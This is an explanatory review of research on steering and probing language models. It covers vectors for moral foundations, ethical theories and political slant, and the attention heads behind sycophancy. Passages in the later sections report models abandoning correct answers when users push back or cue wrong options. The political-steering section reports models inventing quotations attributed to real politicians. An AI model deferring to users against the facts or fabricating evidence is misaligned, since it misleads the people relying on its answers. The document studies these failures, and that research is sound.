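Moral foundations theory divides morality differently from Schwartz's list. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the theory's five original foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and half were their instruction-tuned versions.

The researchers expanded a published set of moral scenarios to about 200 for each moral foundation and added about 200 breaches of social convention. A foundation's vector is the average activation at the last token of its scenarios minus the average for the breaches of convention. Subtracting the second average should remove whatever the model encodes about rule-breaking in general.

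To check the vectors on ordinary language, they ran the models on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's activation lay along the matching vector. They compared these scores with the scores of non-moral posts:

separation = average distance between the two sets of scores / spread within the sets

In the base models, the separation at the best layer ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, and all five foundations were detectable in all seven models. So models learn to distinguish moral topics by predicting text, without any instruction tuning. The effect of instruction tuning depends on the developer. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

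Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, but another of their measures shows weaker separation. In the median base model, a randomly chosen post about authority scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure is 56%, and guessing would give 50%. These results come from the layer where the separation was largest, so they are somewhat optimistic.

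Some foundations are also hard to tell apart. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, with separations of only 0.06 to 0.27. In 12 of the models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups it with care. A company would probably find it difficult to make an assistant stress loyalty without also making it more deferential to authority.

For each foundation, the researchers took the ten SAE features closest to its vector in each layer they examined, and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activate them. In Llama-3.1-8B, care has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Features for authority respond to government regulation and hierarchical roles, and one for sanctity responds to the religious education of Christian children.

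Yu and colleagues added the vectors to the models and scored their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire on a five-point scale. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering with the ten closest SAE features was more effective than using the vectors in 17 of the 20 cases where they tried it. The vectors also shifted answers about Schwartz's values and political ideology in the directions that psychologists would expect.

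These effects are modest. The researchers express the strength of a push as a fraction of the residual stream's length, and report that the model kept its general abilities at strengths up to 0.20. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose by 1.42 points per unit of strength, so a push of 0.20 raises it by about 0.28 points. In the base version, the same push would raise it by about 0.08. It isn't clear that a user would notice either change.

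The vectors may also represent topics rather than moral positions, since nearly all of the described features are topics. A feature that responds to government regulation could be equally active in a text that praises regulation and one that attacks it. The questionnaire does measure approval, but a vector that made the model rate every moral consideration as more important would also raise the care score. To find out whether a vector promotes care in particular, researchers have to compare it with vectors for competing moral positions.

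### Vectors for competing ethical frameworks

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made this kind of comparison for two ethical theories. Under Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule it follows, while under act utilitarianism it depends on the welfare the act produces. The theories often support the same choice for different reasons. For example, a Kantian might object to deceiving a friend because it treats the friend merely as a means, and a utilitarian might object because the lie would do more harm than good.

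The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They recorded the activation at the last token of each moral dilemma under a neutral instruction to give a decision and explain it, and again under an instruction that names and defines one of the theories. The vector for that theory is the average difference between the two activations. They built the Kantian and utilitarian vectors from the same dilemmas, then added them to the models at layer 20 of 32 on new dilemmas.

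Another model then scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. The scoring gave no credit for merely naming a theory or reaching its verdict. The main measure compares the two vectors on the same score:

specificity = ½ × [ (Kantian score with Kantian vector − Kantian score with utilitarian vector) + (utilitarian score with utilitarian vector − utilitarian score with Kantian vector) ]

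Specificity should be well above zero if each vector moves replies towards its own theory in particular, and close to zero if both vectors just make replies more philosophical, even though each would still raise its own theory's score. A comparison with random vectors couldn't distinguish these cases, because random vectors don't make replies more philosophical. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12 (about 0.08) would be too small to be useful. They also calculated specificity for the written instructions.

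| Model | Specificity of the instructions | Specificity of the vectors | Pairs of identical replies with the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.02 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 33% |

The figures cover 32 dilemmas, with the vectors at the higher of the two main strengths. The instructions separated the theories almost perfectly, but the two vectors had practically the same effect. In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's reply scored 0.83 for both theories. The Kantian instruction changed this to 1.00 and 0.00. With either vector, both scores stayed at 0.83, and the text barely changed.

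The vectors in this test were fairly weak, at most half as strong as the change that the instruction produces at that point. Xu and Sun therefore also tried them at the full strength of that change and at double it. Only OLMo's pair reached a specificity above 1/12, scoring 0.14 at double strength with a marked loss of quality. Using other layers, or three layers at once, did not help much either.

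A second scoring model, from another developer, classified the results in the same way. The two models' Kantian scores correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34), and no people rated the replies, but the finding that replies were identical doesn't depend on the scoring.

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors behave alike because they point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.90. Any two vectors have a shared part, which is half their sum, and a specific part, which is half their difference. For (3, 1) and (3, −1), these are (3, 0) and (0, 1). For the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, the specific part accounts for only 5% to 8% of their squared length, so a company that adds the Kantian vector mostly adds what the utilitarian vector also contains.

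One remedy is to use only the specific part. At its natural strength, this part achieved about a tenth of what the instructions did, no more than a random vector of ordinary strength. Larger pushes had a real effect, but one far weaker than that of a single sentence in a prompt. They achieved between a quarter and four tenths of what the instructions did before quality suffered, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors.

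Xu and Sun then tried to reproduce the instruction's effect exactly. They ran the model with the Kantian instruction, saved the activations at the last token of the prompt in all layers, and patched them into a run with the neutral instruction. The patched model had the same next-token probabilities as the instructed one, but the rest of its reply showed almost none of the difference between the theories. This is probably because attention heads attend to the instruction again for every new token, and the patched run has no Kantian instruction.

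Tone was easier. Xu and Sun built vectors for optimism and pessimism in the same way, and their cosine similarity was only 0.2 to 0.5. At double strength, the vectors' specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, which is 25% to 40% of what the corresponding instructions achieved. This may be one reason steering has worked better for emotions than for ethical theories.

### A moral view or something more general

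The shared part of the framework vectors seems to encode a request to apply some framework. It points in nearly the same direction as the change produced by an instruction to use an unspecified ethical framework. It is less similar to the change produced by a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions, so added text alone doesn't explain it. Virtue ethics and two kinds of contract theory also share it. It isn't specific to ethics, because it has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by instructions to take an economic and a legal perspective.

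Added alone, the utilitarian vector moved replies towards Kantian reasoning, though the effect was clearly larger than a random vector's in only one of the three models. A company that used it could therefore end up with a slightly more Kantian assistant.

Another possibility is that moral vectors encode approval. Xu and Sun describe an earlier workshop paper, by Xu and two other co-authors, that covered eleven models and six moral frameworks. It derived vectors by contrasting one framework with another, which should cancel the request to apply a framework. The vectors could still replace one another, and the paper linked what they shared to endorsement. The two explanations are compatible because contrasting a framework with a neutral instruction would mainly pick up the request, while contrasting two frameworks could remove the request and leave approval.

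ValueLocate contrasts a model playing someone who holds a value with the same model playing someone who rejects it. Both sides tell the model to play a person, so the effect of that instruction cancels. But a description of someone who rejects kindness probably sounds worse than one of someone who values it, and some of the located neurons may respond to that difference. Yu and colleagues checked their scenarios for a related problem. The wording for loyalty was more positive than the wording for breaches of convention, and the wording for authority was more negative, so a simple difference in sentiment can't explain all five foundation vectors. Sentiment could still contribute to some of them, and the check measured how positive the wording was, which is not quite the same as approval.

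The best evidence for more specific content comes from Han and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which players can gain power by behaving badly. The power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and the benevolence vector reduced both. Approval or compliance alone would not easily produce these opposite effects. However, power and benevolence are far apart in Schwartz's theory. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues found that the vectors for security and self-direction point in similar directions, although the theory treats these values as opposed.

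The pension provider could test its own vector with little extra work. It would build a second vector, for stimulation, from the same kind of material, add each vector to the model separately, and ask about the steady job and the year of travel. If both replies recommend staying in the job, or both turn into a balanced discussion of what matters in life, the security vector controls something more general than security.

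## Political stance and framing

A newspaper may want its assistant to describe a tax cut without praising or criticising it. This is difficult because the assistant can take a side through the facts it picks, the experts it quotes or one loaded word. If political slant lies along a direction inside the model, the newspaper could push answers towards the middle or remove the slant. Researchers have found directions that change how models write about politics, sometimes dramatically. It is less clear what these directions represent, and removing one has not reliably made a model neutral.

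### Probing with politicians' names

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied politicians whose ideology had already been scored from their votes in the US Congress. The score, called DW-NOMINATE, runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers prompted three 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, to write a statement by each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021. They recorded the output of every attention head on the prompt, which contained the politician's name and almost nothing else political. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict the scores of half the politicians and tested it on the other half.

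The best head in each model ranked the unseen politicians with a correlation of about 0.85. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, so luck doesn't explain the result. Most of the good heads were in the middle layers.

Most of this correlation could come from party labels, though, because the two American parties vote so differently. Suppose they were equal in size and every Democrat voted to the left of every Republican. A probe that detected only each politician's party, and ordered the members of each party at random, would score 0.75. The probes do seem to pick up some differences within a party as well.

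Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant, so the heads encode something more general than memorised voting scores.

To steer the models, they changed the outputs of the 16 to 96 best heads:

x′ = x + α × σ × θ

Here x is the head's output, θ is the probe's weights, σ is the typical spread of the head's activations, and α is the strength, which ranges from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum.

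With at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science. Strengths beyond 30 in either direction made the text incoherent or thin. On gun control and climate change, steering the models to the left also made the essays longer.

The most accurate heads were not always in the best layers for steering. Vicuna's most accurate head is in layer 24 of 32, but Kim and colleagues found that interventions from the middle to the last layers had almost no effect.

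### Steering in five languages

A publisher with editions in several countries would want one vector to work in all of them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of the instructions per language. Larger models' answers were more left-libertarian, and answers in English were usually among the most left-libertarian. In some models, answers in Turkish and Slovenian were closer to the centre or on the authoritarian right.

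The researchers steered only one of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on 2,560 English texts labelled liberal or conservative and chose the 256 attention heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total. At each of these heads, they added the difference between the mean activations for the two labels rather than the probe weights. In English, this moved the model's compass position towards the intended side under all 11 paraphrases.

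The English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but in three of these languages the model often stopped giving valid answers. The table shows the average number of answers, out of 62, that were refusals or irrelevant text at a strength of 25.

| Language | Before steering | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
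| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

In Turkish, the model lost more than half of its answers when steered to the liberal side, but none when steered to the conservative side. In Romanian, it lost more when steered to the conservative side. A compass position based on half a questionnaire is hard to compare with one based on all of it, so the shifts in these languages are less reliable than the English one.

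Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the languages differ because the model saw different amounts of each in training. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because Llama-3.1 officially supports French but not Slovenian, yet Slovenian held up much better.

### A partisan direction from tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a single direction in the residual stream of the same model, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe at each layer to tell Republican from Democratic tweets. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. (If tweets by the same politician appeared in both the training and the test data, some of this could come from personal habits of style.)

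Tam chose layer 18 because the signal was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text. There were two interventions, where h is the residual stream and ω is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1:

ablation: h′ = h − (h · ω) ω

amplification: h′ = h + α|h| ω

Ablation removes the residual stream's component along the direction. Amplification adds a vector along the direction, pointing toward the political left or right, with a length 15% to 30% that of the residual stream.

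The 150 test prompts were mostly unfinished sentences on contested issues. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive coverage for every American when pushed to the left, and with a description of the policy as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. Its completions on the minimum wage cited a left-leaning institute for the benefits or a libertarian one for the costs, depending on the direction.

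Tam describes the changes as systematic and predictable, but does not report how often the answers moved in the intended direction, and some of the printed examples did not. The model's answers were against repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, its answer was against the idea when pushed left and partly in favour when pushed right, the reverse of what one would expect.

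The steered model also invented evidence by attributing made-up statements to real people, including Barack Obama and the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. It usually picked someone from the side it was arguing for. For a newspaper, this is much worse than a slanted adjective. But the partisan steering may not be the main cause, since ablation also produced a fake newspaper byline. The model probably continues unfinished sentences about politics as if it were writing a news article. Comparing these completions with unsteered ones, and with ones steered in random directions by the same amount, would show how much the partisan direction adds to the fabrication.

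Steering affected the model's answers to some questions that don't mention politics. Asked where to move in the United States, the model recommended cities such as Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change.

Ablation would interest the newspaper most, but its results were uneven. The ablated model wrote a bland biography of Bernie Sanders, yet it ended the sentence on Medicare for All with a conservative argument and the one on Obamacare with a left-leaning one. Tam offers three possible reasons: the model's political lean may be spread through its weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may restore what ablation removed.

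Tam's experiments don't establish the larger claim the title refers to, that the model infers a user's politics and reflects them back. They show that the direction correlates with the party of a tweet's author, and that pushing along it changes the generated text. None of them includes a user who signals a side and then asks a question. Models often defer to a user's stated opinion, but it isn't known whether this direction is responsible.

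### One axis or several

Many people's political views don't fit on a single left-right direction. France's National Front, for example, had a far-right reputation but some left-wing economic policies.

The difference in means separated the parties much less well than the probe did, putting 72% of random pairs in the right order. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but the probe's weights are also a single direction. The gap is more likely because tweets differ in many ways unrelated to party, which a trained probe learns to discount and a difference in means does not.

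Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, tested the question more directly. They defined four dimensions, each with a left and a right pole:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

GPT-4o wrote statements about events from 970 news headlines, one for each pole of each political dimension. The researchers computed separate vectors for each dimension in eight small models. If one axis were enough to describe political stance, the left-wing vectors from different dimensions should point in similar directions.

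In an early layer of Llama-3-8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, was very similar to the one for civil authority, a right-wing position, with a correlation of 0.85. By layer 28 of 32, the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model confuses the two positions at first and separates them in later layers. The early similarity may come partly from shared wording, since their key terms for both positions include "regulation". Either way, a vector from an early layer could easily push the model's answers left on economic policy and right on civil liberties at the same time.

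A single probe trained on left versus right in general did almost as well as the separate probes on held-out statements of the same kind. On statements from other sources, its accuracy fell, while the separate probes stayed accurate. This suggests that the model represents political stance along several directions rather than one, though the test was not fully independent. The new statements came from a political quiz that the researchers had also used for their definitions, and from a media-bias site that they had also used for their headlines.

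A single axis therefore seems adequate for telling American partisans apart, because their views on different issues tend to be correlated. Setting economic and social views separately requires separate directions, and it isn't yet known how independently these can steer a model. Hu and colleagues give examples of steered answers on economic questions, such as whether inherited wealth is legitimate, but leave the use of several vectors at once to future work. Their results were sensitive to steering strength. On the inheritance question, Mistral-7B's answer was enthusiastically supportive at a rightward strength of 2 but degenerated into repeated phrases at 2.5.

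### What a political direction represents

A direction that steers well might represent the model's own stance, meaning the side its answers favour when nobody has assigned it one. But it might instead represent recognition of a speaker's stance, which is needed to continue or summarise a senator's speech, or the vocabulary of a side, such as "working families" or "job creators". The newspaper wants to change the model's own stance. If it removed the recognition of speakers' stances instead, the assistant might become worse at reporting what politicians think.

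Vocabulary can't fully explain why the probes of Kim and colleagues work, because their prompts contained names and hardly any political words. English vectors also work in other languages, which suggests that they capture more than particular words. Tam's direction is more likely to reflect vocabulary because it comes from tweets. Tam used an SAE to break the layer's activations into features, and five of the ten that best predicted party responded to recognisable talking points. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement and energy. Such a feature may track the disputes of a few years rather than conservatism.

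The best evidence that the probes detect a speaker's stance comes from essays that present both sides. Kim and colleagues ran one of their probes on each token of an essay about immigration. The reading was liberal where the essay listed supporters' arguments and conservative where it listed opponents'. The model's own stance presumably did not change partway through, so the probe seems to follow whichever view the text presents at that point. An editor who used the probe to monitor for bias would have to look at the balance of readings over a whole article.

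Adopting a viewpoint also changes how a model represents more than political terms. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) had models take on liberal and conservative perspectives and examined how they represented the 10,000 most common English words. Representations consistent with the assigned perspective formed only in the second half of the layers.

The evidence is weakest for a direction that holds the model's own stance. Removing such a direction should remove the political lean from answers given without a persona, but Tam's ablation often left a lean. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B to the right and asked it whether taxing the rich to help the poor was positive or negative. Most of the later layers favoured "negative", but the last two switched to "subject", probably the start of a reply that the question is subjective. They interpret this as a gap between what the model intends and what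 it says, but their steering caused the negative verdict, so it can't count as the model's own opinion.

The newspaper could test whether the direction tracks vocabulary, the speaker's party or the position argued for. It could write a case for the tax cut in the language of the left, saying that nurses and cleaners deserve to keep more of their pay, and attribute one copy to a Democrat and another to a Republican. If the direction tracked vocabulary, both versions would score as left-wing. If it tracked the speaker's party, the score would change with the name. If it tracked the position, both would score as right-wing. To connect the direction with the model's own stance, the newspaper would still have to show that it predicts and controls what the model writes when given no side to argue.

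### What persona prompts achieve

Telling a model which politics to adopt takes far less work than locating a direction. Debevc and colleagues tested such instructions on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using a persona for each quarter of the political compass and one for the centre. They counted the share of questionnaire answers that leaned the requested way, which would be 50% by chance.

In Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the Gemma models, the share of answers to economic questions that leaned right rose from 29% without a persona to 85% with a libertarian-right persona. The smallest model stayed at 50% whatever the persona. In general, answers differed more clearly between personas in the larger models.

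The authoritarian-left persona was the least successful. Averaged over the seven larger models, 74% of economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian. Without a persona, the same models gave left-wing economic answers 62% of the time and authoritarian social answers 37% of the time. The instruction therefore moved both axes by a similar amount, 10 to 12 points. Debevc and colleagues describe the result as a failure on the social axis, but the social answers ended near the middle because they had started well on the libertarian side. Separate economic and civil vectors might work better, if they can be combined.

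The result for the centrist persona matters more to the newspaper. The persona made Gemma 3 27B state its positions more mildly but changed them little. The share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from about 60% to between 20% and 26%. But 64% of economic answers were still left-leaning, compared with 71% before, and the share of libertarian social answers hardly changed.

These are multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how a centrist instruction would change the wording of an article about a tax cut. They also can't be compared directly with the steering results, which come from other models and mostly use other measures. To find out whether steering works better than an instruction, the newspaper would have to test both on the same model and have people with different political views rate the articles for slant and check the quotations.

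## Deference to the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to defer to the user's view. If a newspaper removes the slant from its assistant, sycophancy may bring the slant back as soon as a reader states an opinion. Sycophancy matters for almost any customisation that makes an assistant more pleasant, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warm models.

*BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, notes that a user's objection may contain valid evidence, so changing an answer in response can be a rational update rather than sycophancy. Most researchers who look for the mechanism behind sycophancy therefore use factual questions and user messages that offer no real evidence.

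### Heads that respond to disagreement

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA and then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned a correct answer on 21% of the questions and corrected a wrong one on 11%.

The researchers trained probes to tell replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, and the best on MLP outputs was 97.3% accurate. Only a few attention heads, in the middle layers, gave accurate probes. They then pushed the activations at each kind of site away from the sycophantic direction. In the table, "abandoned" is the share of correct first answers that became wrong, and "final accuracy" is the share of all second answers that were correct.

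| Method | Gemma: abandoned | Gemma: final accuracy | Llama: abandoned | Llama: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Steering MLP outputs | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Steering attention heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
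| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, although probes on the residual stream were more accurate. In Llama, steering the heads halved the share of abandoned answers. The result for Gemma is much weaker. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. About half of Gemma's gain in final accuracy also came from correcting wrong first answers after the challenge.

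Steering the heads hardly changed the accuracy of first answers, while the instruction raised it by 10 points in Gemma and 7 in Llama. On questions from two other test sets, steering reduced the share of abandoned answers by 1 to 8 points.

Genadi and colleagues compared the attention patterns of the 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. During the second reply, the top heads attended mostly to the user's disagreement and to the model's apology, such as "You are absolutely right". The bottom heads spread their attention more evenly over the dialogue. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the disagreement. But steering changes a head's output after the head has gathered its information, so it can't directly change what that head attends to.

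The sycophantic direction also differs from the truthfulness direction in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made more of its answers correct, but Gemma abandoned correct answers at least as often as before. A company therefore can't assume that a truthfulness vector will also stop its assistant from deferring to users.

### From the cue to the answer

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study a wider range of errors. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue, meaning text that points to a wrong option without real evidence. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

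They searched for the responsible heads by activation patching. For each question that a model answered wrongly because of the cue, they ran the model on the same question without the cue. They then copied one head's output from that run into the run with the cue, at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. They ranked the heads by how often this restored the correct answer. Patching the top eight together restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while patching eight random heads restored at most 8%.

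The eight heads could still have been a mixture, with two for each of the four types of cue. To check this, Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three of the types and tested them on the fourth. The table shows how many correct answers these heads restored.

| Type of cue left out when choosing heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is B") | 90% | 75% |
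| A fake earlier answer attributed to the model | 98% | 60% |
| An irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 81% | 69% |
| An earlier example that gives the same question a wrong answer | 93% | 69% |

The same heads seem to contribute to all four biases, at least in these two models. The effect is more spread out in the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where the top eight heads restored only 44%.

Some of the heads, which the researchers call readers, attend mostly to the letter of the cued option. Others, called writers, strongly affect the answer but usually attend elsewhere. This suggests that readers pick up the letter and writers pass it on, but the researchers tested that connection only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three readers restored 17 of 76 correct answers, but only 1 when the researchers held the writers at their cued activations. Patching three random heads from the same layers restored 10, or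 3 with the writers held, so the writers also pass on information from other heads. The researchers call this shared set of heads a circuit, but they have tested only one connection in it, and only partly.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, show more precisely when a user's opinion enters the computation. They compared adding a wrong opinion to a prompt with swapping the letters of two options, which also changes the answer letter but involves no deference. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the residual stream at the last token began to undo the effect of the opinion around layer 12, but did not affect the result of the swap until layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer, and biases the selection.

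A few early heads carry the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion is spread over more heads. Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so they do more than copy a letter or a name. But only four were the same when the user just asked, "Are you sure?" Other heads then carried the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Genadi and colleagues used this kind of challenge, so the heads they steered may not be the ones that respond to a stated opinion.

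### What exists before post-training

Gupta and colleagues found that most base models already follow cues before post-training turns them into assistants. Post-training is still an obvious possible cause of deference, because human raters can prefer replies that agree with them. But on plain-text questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B could answer, the base model gave up the correct answer to follow the cue on 75%, and the assistant did so on 58%.

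In chat format, the same comparison gives 0% before post-training and 48% after. This is weak evidence that post-training causes caving, because base models rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, post-training significantly reduced caving in four of the six models tested.

The researchers also copied weights from a base model into three readers and three writers in its fine-tuned version, replacing the weights that determine what these heads attend to and what they write. The caving rate was 81% to 82% afterwards, compared with 80% before. It should have fallen if post-training had built the behaviour into those weights. However, the heads still received their input from the fine-tuned layers around them, so post-training may have changed how the model uses them.

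### What post-training changes

Ordinary assistant training is enough to make the heads active in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 200 general examples that contained no cues. They tested it on prompts chosen because Meta's own assistant version gives the cued wrong answer on them. The fine-tuned model gave that answer 86% to 94% of the time, up from about a fifth before fine-tuning. A version trained on 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. Even 200 coding examples raised the rate to between 81% and 91%.

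Patching the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the errors in the models trained on general examples, and 37% to 58% in those trained on code. Deference can therefore appear even when no training example rewards it. These results do not predict what happens when a company fine-tunes a finished assistant, in which the heads are already active.

A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that can be checked automatically, usually made the models defer more. Some developers of open models publish the versions saved between stages of post-training, so Gupta and colleagues could compare models after DPO with the same models after this final stage. Susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.12.

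To find the cause, they ran each version with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt, in the six layers just below the readers. They then calculated

share moved = (susceptibility after the swap − own susceptibility) / (other version's susceptibility − own susceptibility)

A share of 1 would mean that the swap made one version as susceptible as the other. For suggested answers, the share was 0.61 to 0.73 in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, so most of the increase seems to come from changes in where these layers direct attention. Some random sets of layers worked equally well in Tulu, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included the layer with the main writer. With that layer excluded, none of 20 new random sets per model moved the difference by as much as 0.3.

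The increase is not inevitable. Meta's assistant comes from the same base model as Tulu-3-8B, but its susceptibility was about 0.15 lower than that of Tulu's final version.

### Turning down attention to the cue

If the heads cause trouble by attending to the cue, a simple remedy is to make the model attend to it less. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on the cue by a factor λ in every layer and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. If a head gives a share c of its attention to the cue, the new share is

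λc / (λc + 1 − c)

With λ at 0.1, a share of 30% falls to about 4%.

When the user said "I think the answer is X" and X was wrong, Gemma-2-2B chose X 84% of the time, up from 14% without the suggestion. Scaling attention by 0.1 lowered this to 31%, removing 75% of the suggestion's effect. But when the user suggested the right answer, the same scaling removed 76% of the accuracy that the suggestion had added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, scaling removed 85% of the effect of wrong suggestions and 60% of the accuracy added by right ones.

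An assistant changed in this way would be harder to mislead but would ignore useful corrections. The method also requires knowing which words form the cue, which is easy in a test and much harder in a real conversation. Still, the unmodified model is clearly too easy to influence. Gemma-2-2B chose the suggested option 71% of the time even when the user said they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong.

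### What a shared circuit predicts

If the same heads serve several behaviours, changing them to reduce one behaviour should also affect the others, and a company that knows which heads are involved should be able to tell which behaviours to check. For example, if a company adjusts these heads to make its assistant less ready to accept suggested answers, the assistant should also rely less on its own earlier answers and on worked examples in the prompt. Relying less on worked examples could be a loss, since many companies use them to show the assistant what they want.

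Gupta and colleagues tested only part of this prediction. Heads chosen without using one type of cue also controlled the response to that type, which is good evidence that the biases share heads. But patching requires a second run without the cue, so it isn't a practical remedy. To test the rest of the prediction, researchers could train a model to resist one bias, perhaps by fine-tuning only the 3% of neurons most involved, and then measure the other biases. Gupta and colleagues only suggest that a single remedy could cover several biases.

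Knowing the circuit may help a company find where to look for side effects, but the reinforcement learning results indicate that the size of those effects would be hard to predict. In Tulu-3-8B, susceptibility rose by 0.13 for wrongly answered examples but by only 0.01 for suggested answers, although both rely largely on the same heads.

The prediction is also much weaker for ordinary conversation. When models answered open questions instead of choosing a letter, patching the heads restored only 16% of the abandoned answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching random heads restored almost as many. But Chen and colleagues found that eight of their top ten opinion heads were the same for open questions. Perhaps the early heads that carry an opinion are used in both formats, while some of the heads in Gupta and colleagues' set mainly help to choose a letter.

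None of these experiments trained a model to be warm. A company with a warm assistant could patch the opinion heads and see whether the extra agreement with false beliefs disappears. If it does, warmth training probably acts through the same heads.

### Separate directions for different kinds of sycophancy

Other researchers emphasise the differences between forms of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means vectors for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement vectors were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.99), but by layer 25 their similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise vector was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

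Steering was also selective. Adding the vector for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 17 points across layers, and changed neither of the other behaviours by more than about 1 point on average. Steering was less selective for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where it changed praise by 39 points and another behaviour by up to 8. Unlike turning down attention to the cue, steering could in principle reduce false agreement without reducing true agreement. However, the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims in the main experiments, so the researchers mostly showed that they could increase false agreement, whereas a company would want to reduce it.

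These results are compatible with the shared heads. A head can write different vectors into the residual stream depending on the text, so behaviours with separate directions can still depend on the same heads. The studies also cover different behaviours, since none of Gupta and colleagues' cues involves praise.

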